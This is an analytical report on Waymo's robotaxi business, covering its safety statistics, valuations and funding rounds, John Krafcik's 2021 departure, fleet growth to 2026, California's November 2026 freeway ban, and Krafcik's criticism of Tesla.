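The only contact in driverless operation happened in September 2020, when another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo van and the other vehicle's airbag went off. In the worst event, which was simulated, an oncoming car turned left across a van's path.

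More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo counted every switch out of automated driving as a takeover, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety.

Other road users broke a rule or made a mistake in nearly all of the 47 events, including the eight most severe. The vans never ran off the road or hit a fixed object, which together account for 27% of fatal crashes on comparable American roads. But a car can be hard to predict even when it is not legally at fault. In 15 of the 16 rear-end events another vehicle ran into the van, and in five of these the other driver failed to respond in time when the van slowed for a turn. That fits what residents had said about sudden stops. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that in three events where a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into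 a van that had just stopped, the van may have stopped in a way the other person did not expect.

The record was long enough to show moderate to large differences in minor crashes, but far too short to measure deadly ones. At the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.08 deaths in 6.1 million miles. Even a system five times as deadly would have about a two-in-three chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The cars drove only 65,000 miles without a safety driver, about five years of driving for one average American, so nearly all of the evidence about driverless cars came from cars with a safety driver.

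The simulations are also uncertain, because a real driver might have braked earlier or later than the model did. Waymo's counts are hard to compare with police statistics because they include contacts at walking pace that nobody would report. More recent evidence is much stronger. eWeek's *Waymo Eyes $16B Raise at Roughly $110B Valuation* reported in early 2026 that Waymo's robotaxis had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human-driven vehicles.

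### Morgan Stanley cuts its estimate by 40%

Morgan Stanley lowered its estimate of Waymo's value from $175 billion to $105 billion in September 2019, mainly because Waymo was slow to remove safety drivers. A robotaxi with a safety driver has the same wage bill as an ordinary taxi, but much more expensive equipment. Bloomberg reported that the bank now expected lower profits from ride-hailing, because Waymo would use more safety drivers and lose money for longer. The bank also expected self-driving goods delivery to develop more slowly.

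Delay alone would probably not explain the 40% cut. At an assumed discount rate of 10% a year, a three-year delay removes about 25% of the value. To lose 40%, profits would have to arrive about 5.4 years late. The bank had also changed its view of costs and deliveries, so it did not need to assume so long a delay. Its analyst, Brian Nowak, remained optimistic about the long term.

### The first outside investors

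On 2 March 2020 Waymo announced that it had raised $2.25 billion in its first round with outside investors. The private equity firm Silver Lake, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, led the round. The car-parts maker Magna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the car dealer AutoNation and Alphabet itself also took part, according to Waymo. Later investments brought the final total to $3.2 billion, according to Alphabet (2020).

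That would cover about three years of costs if Alphabet was spending at least $1 billion a year on Waymo, as The Information had reported. Marinova (2020), in *The autonomous vehicle war is very much a money war*, pointed out that Alphabet no longer had to pay these costs alone. Alphabet probably still supplied several hundred million dollars of the round, since the value of outside stakes in all its subsidiaries rose by only $2.5 billion in the first half of 2020, mainly because of Waymo.

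As part of the deal, Waymo also set up an operating board, its first outside oversight, with seats for Egon Durban of Silver Lake and Ryan Selwood of the Canadian pension fund, according to Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Raises $2.25 Billion For Driverless Cars* (2020). Krafcik, who in 2016 had compared the mood at Waymo to that of a venture-backed start-up, said that further funding rounds would follow and that Waymo might one day become completely independent of Alphabet.

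Krafcik would not say how the investors valued Waymo. CleanTechnica's *Waymo, Worth Way Less Than First Thought, Is Pondering Its Future* (2020) cited a Financial Times report that participants in the round were discussing a $30 billion valuation. An AP story in Fortune (2026) gives about the same figure but attributes it to analysts. The figure is probably about right, though Waymo never published it.

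CleanTechnica mocked Morgan Stanley for the gap between the $30 billion valuation and the bank's original $175 billion estimate, but the two figures measure different things. A funding-round valuation comes from a sale. If investors pay $3 billion for a tenth of a company, the whole is worth $30 billion at that price. Morgan Stanley's estimate came from a forecast of profits decades away, and the bank did not have to buy anything at that value. Investors also need to allow for the chance that the business fails. Someone who believed that a successful Waymo would be worth $105 billion, but gave it only a two-in-seven chance of success, would value the company at $30 billion. The lower figure is the better guide to what Waymo was worth in 2020, because investors were putting in their own money at that price.

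### Waymo Via

In the same announcement, Waymo combined its local delivery and long-distance trucking into one business, Waymo Via. Krafcik had said in November 2018 that he wanted a "material impact" on trucking and logistics within a couple of years, and goods accounted for about half of Morgan Stanley's original estimate. The business was still small. Waymo was working with the parcel company UPS on deliveries between distribution centres around Phoenix, and AutoNation, which had just put $50 million into the funding round, planned to move car parts in Waymo's minivans.

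## Krafcik's departure in 2021 and what became of the 2018 plans

Krafcik stepped down as chief executive on 2 April 2021, six months after Waymo opened driverless rides to its customers near Phoenix. Waymo had outside investors by then, but its driverless service covered only part of one metropolitan area, and it had taken few of the 82,000 vehicles it could order under the 2018 agreements. His successors expanded the ride service and postponed most of the other plans. By late 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week with about 4,000 vehicles.

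### The resignation

In *Capstone of my career*, an email to staff that Waymo published, Krafcik wrote that he wanted to "kick-off new adventures". He planned to rest, travel, and see friends and family, and he would stay on as an adviser. NDTV linked these plans to the end of the pandemic, though Krafcik did not mention the pandemic in his email.

Krafcik said that in his five and a half years the company had become a separate Alphabet subsidiary, found partners among carmakers and suppliers, and raised $3.25 billion. He also said its cars had driven "autonomously" for tens of millions of miles in 25 American cities, and its software for more than 20 billion miles in simulation. Waymo had counted only 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix by September 2020, so nearly all of the road miles were driven with a safety driver. Krafcik put the Phoenix service at "thousands of miles each week".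 Even at 9,000 miles a week, it would have covered only about as much distance as 35 average American drivers.

Two of Krafcik's deputies took over as joint chief executives. Dmitri Dolgov, the chief technology officer, who had been on the project since 2009, would run the technology, and Tekedra Mawakana, the chief operating officer, would run the business. Mawakana is a lawyer who had worked at eBay and Yahoo, according to FreightWaves' *Krafcik steps down as CEO of autonomous driving leader Waymo*.

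### Outside explanations

FreightWaves called the announcement a surprise, and outsiders looked for reasons beyond those Krafcik gave, including slow progress. NDTV pointed out that Waymo still served only the Phoenix area, that estimates of its value had fallen from $175 billion to about $30 billion, and that it was not believed to have made money under Krafcik. NDTV did not report that he lost his job because of these problems, though they would have been a plausible reason. It attributed the fall in value to the difficulty of the technology, which had surprised the whole industry.

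Brad Templeton, the former project member, focused more on the successors. In *Waymo CEO Krafcik Steps Down; New Co-CEOs Come From Tech, Not Auto* (2021), he observed that neither had a background in the car industry. Their careers are better evidence of what Waymo wanted next than of why Krafcik left. The choice makes sense. Google had hired Krafcik to win over carmakers, but by 2021 Waymo had agreements with several, and its biggest problem was getting the software to work in more places.

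Waymo's finance chief and the head of its programmes with carmakers also left that spring. Their exits are consistent with a turn away from the car industry, but a change of chief executive often leads other executives to leave.

Michael Ramsey, the Gartner analyst who had compared the 2017 driverless tests to a moon landing, told FreightWaves that Krafcik "mostly did what he was brought in to do", which was to turn research into a commercial product. But Ramsey found Waymo's business strategy "a bit murky". None of these accounts includes evidence that anyone pushed Krafcik out. The reasons he gave are vague, as is usual, but may well be true.

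### What happened to the vehicle orders

Neither FCA nor Waymo has disclosed how many of the 62,000 minivans Waymo received, and neither appears to have explained the shortfall. The best available figures are the 600 that FCA had delivered by May 2018 and the 300 or so that were carrying passengers near Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo retired its minivans in 2023 and replaced them with Jaguar I-Paces.

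The order had no minimum, so Waymo may not have broken any commitment. Waymo also had little use for tens of thousands of minivans, because its service needed only a few hundred. By the time it was ready to grow, it was putting its newer equipment on the I-Pace.

The Jaguar order also fell far short. There is no public delivery total for the I-Paces either, but in May 2025 Waymo said it had more than 1,500 vehicles and would add about 2,000 more I-Paces through 2026. That suggests a total of roughly 3,500, less than a fifth of the 20,000 announced in 2018. Jaguar has since stopped making the car.

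Waymo's next vehicle is the Ojai, an electric van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). InsideEVs reported that Waymo also plans to use Hyundai's Ioniq 5. The newer vehicles should be much cheaper to equip. According to Electrek, the latest version of the Waymo Driver has 42% fewer sensors and costs less than $20,000 per vehicle, half as much as the previous one. The old equipment therefore cost up to $40,000 per vehicle and would have added as much as $800 million to the $1.4 billion list price of the full Jaguar order.

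### The fleet in 2026

Waymo had 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 and about 4,000 in October. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), a Semafor report, says the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with borrowed money. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money, 2026), summarising that report, also gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To meet that target, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks, after adding only about 130 vehicles since June.

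The 2027 target happens to match the Jaguar order, so the two plans are easy to compare. The last column assumes that each vehicle would be as busy as in 2026.

| | Jaguar plan, 2018 | Autumn 2026 | Target for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 20,000 | about 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Rides per vehicle per day | 50 | about 18 | 18 |
| Rides per day | 1 million | about 71,000 | about 360,000 |

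Some of the 4,000 vehicles are presumably charging, under repair or not yet in service, so a car that works a full day must give more than 18 rides. Still, 18 is a much better estimate of a robotaxi's daily rides than 50, because it comes from a real service with hills, traffic and quiet hours. If Waymo reaches 20,000 vehicles, it will have the fleet it announced in 2018, but several years late and with about a third of the promised rides.

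Waymo's recent targets have also been optimistic. Earlier in 2026 it was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year, Electrek reported, but in November it was giving just over half a million. In February it planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter*). By the end of October it was operating in 15 cities in total, all American. 中财网 (CFi, 2026), another Chinese financial site, gives 2027 as the launch date for London and Tokyo.

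Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. In 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 a week, most of them with a safety driver.

### Trucking and licensing

When Krafcik left, Waymo was testing trucks between freight hubs in Arizona and Texas and had agreed to supply Daimler, the German truck maker, with self-driving software, FreightWaves reported. In July 2023 Waymo announced that it would delay most of its trucking work and concentrate on ride-hailing.

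This removed about half the case for Morgan Stanley's $175 billion estimate. Investors who buy Waymo shares in 2026 are paying almost entirely for the taxi business.

Licensing has moved even more slowly. Efrati's *Waymo CEO to Automakers* reports that Krafcik presented Waymo to carmakers as a source of new business rather than an enemy. The talks with FCA that Waymo disclosed in 2018 led to a July 2020 agreement that FCA would work only with Waymo on Level 4 technology. In April 2025 Waymo and Toyota announced a preliminary agreement to explore self-driving technology for privately owned cars. But no carmaker appears to sell the public a car with the Waymo Driver.

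A self-driving car is harder to offer to private buyers than as a taxi. Waymo chooses where its taxis go, inspects them daily and can take them off the road, whereas private owners would expect their cars to go anywhere and would maintain them themselves. Krafcik no longer expects such cars soon, and in January 2026 he called it "silly" to think that people would have personal robotaxis in their driveways within two years.

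### What investors pay and what Waymo earns

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, about four times its reported 2020 valuation. In October it took on its first debt, a $5 billion loan led by the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Waymo had first sought a little over $3 billion. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone would cost Waymo about $260 million a year.

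东方财富网 (East Money, 2026) reported that in early December Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion. Blackstone and the venture capital firm Sequoia were in early talks to lead the sale, which had not started. The planned $500 million is less than 0.4% of the company at that price, and the money in such a sale normally goes to the employees. The February round is better evidence of Waymo's value, because investors bought about an eighth of the company.

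Even $140 billion is below Morgan Stanley's August 2018 estimate of $175 billion. A buyer at that price who wanted a return of 10% a year would have needed Waymo to be worth about $360 billion by February 2026. Investors have also put many billions of dollars into the company since 2018, which alone should have raised its value.

Alphabet still does not publish Waymo's results. Other Bets, the line that includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, Hong reported. A year earlier the loss was $1.43 billion. The revenue came mainly from self-driving rides and internet services, a separate business.

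At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo gave about 6.5 million rides in the quarter. Assuming an average fare of $20, a rough guess at its revenue is $130 million, about a third of the total. Other Bets' revenue grew by only 8% in a year, much more slowly than Waymo's rides, so revenue elsewhere in the group probably fell.

Even if all of the revenue were Waymo's, the $126 billion valuation would be about 85 times a year's sales. Investors paying that much must expect Waymo to become many times larger and to stop losing money as it grows. The $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026 would cover about two and a half years of Other Bets' losses at the third-quarter rate, although Waymo also has to buy vehicles.

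### The freeway order of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It made the order public on 17 November, and Kelety (2026) reported it that day for the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

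The department gave two recent incidents as grounds, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass police cars during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo said that at the construction site nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing.

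More seriously, similar incidents had already happened in May. Waymo had responded by pausing freeway rides nationwide, making changes and bringing the rides back gradually from late July, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones. These zones are hard for a system that relies on a detailed map, because the road no longer matches the map and a few cones may mark the difference. In 2016, Dolgov had named construction zones as part of the last 10% of the problem.

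The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all of its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It kept testing on freeways with people at the wheel. Its robotaxis also kept driving on ordinary streets, where they had done nearly all of their driving because Waymo had only offered freeway trips to California passengers since November 2025. Some reports got this wrong, including one from DoNews (2026), a Chinese news site, which wrote that all of Waymo's American robotaxi service had stopped. A notice on the DoNews item says an AI model generated it.

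California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. Until then, trips between suburbs or to an airport take longer, and each car can make fewer of them. Dina noted that federal regulators are also investigating how the robotaxis behave around school buses.

The company's overall safety record is much better than the order might suggest. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a safety driver, over 4,000 times the total of September 2020. According to Waymo's figures, which Nusca quotes, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Differences that large over so many miles are unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths alone are still too rare to measure well, since human drivers would cause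 only three or four over the same distance. The figures are also weak evidence about safety on freeways, where Waymo has carried passengers for less than a year in all.

### Krafcik on Tesla

Krafcik sits on the board of the electric-car maker Rivian and advises start-ups, including Bedrock Robotics, according to CES's *John Krafcik*. Electrek's *Former Waymo CEO on Tesla’s robotaxi launch* also lists him as a board member of Daimler's truck business. He has frequently criticized Tesla since leaving Waymo. He knows the subject well, but Rivian competes with Tesla.

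In early 2025 Krafcik told Germany's *Manager Magazin* that Tesla might "fake" the robotaxi launch it had planned for Austin that June, according to Gizmodo's *Robotaxi Expert Suggests Elon Musk Will Try to ‘Fake’ Cybercabs in June*. Tesla opened its Austin service with an employee in each car. In August Krafcik said he was still waiting for Tesla to launch, because it is "not a robotaxi if there's an employee inside the car", according to The Drive's *Let Me Know When Tesla Launches a Robotaxi*. Waymo One also had employees in its cars when Krafcik opened it in December 2018, so it was not a robotaxi service by that standard either. He also told Business Insider that Tesla had yet to deliver one fully autonomous paid ride, while Waymo was giving a million a month, Automotive World reported.

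Krafcik's newest argument is against Tesla's reliance on cameras alone, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, defends by reasoning that people drive with only eyes and a brain. In January 2026, in comments published in Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026), Krafcik replied that the cameras' vision is much less sharp than a person's. Most have wide lenses, which spread 5 million pixels over a large view. He put their eyesight at 20/60 or 20/70, meaning they must be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can see from 60 or 70. He called this "a really bad case of myopia" and said that lidar and radar add kinds of information that cameras cannot.

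His claim is consistent with the arithmetic. A 5-megapixel sensor is about 2,600 pixels wide, so with a lens that covers 120 degrees, for example, it has about 21 pixels per degree. Normal eyesight is equivalent to about 60 pixels per degree, which puts the camera at roughly 20/56. But a car's cameras cover every direction at once and are not subject to distraction, so their weaker eyesight does not prove that a car relying on them cannot drive safely.

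In one week in October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, and Musk declared victory, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Nationwide, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla each week.
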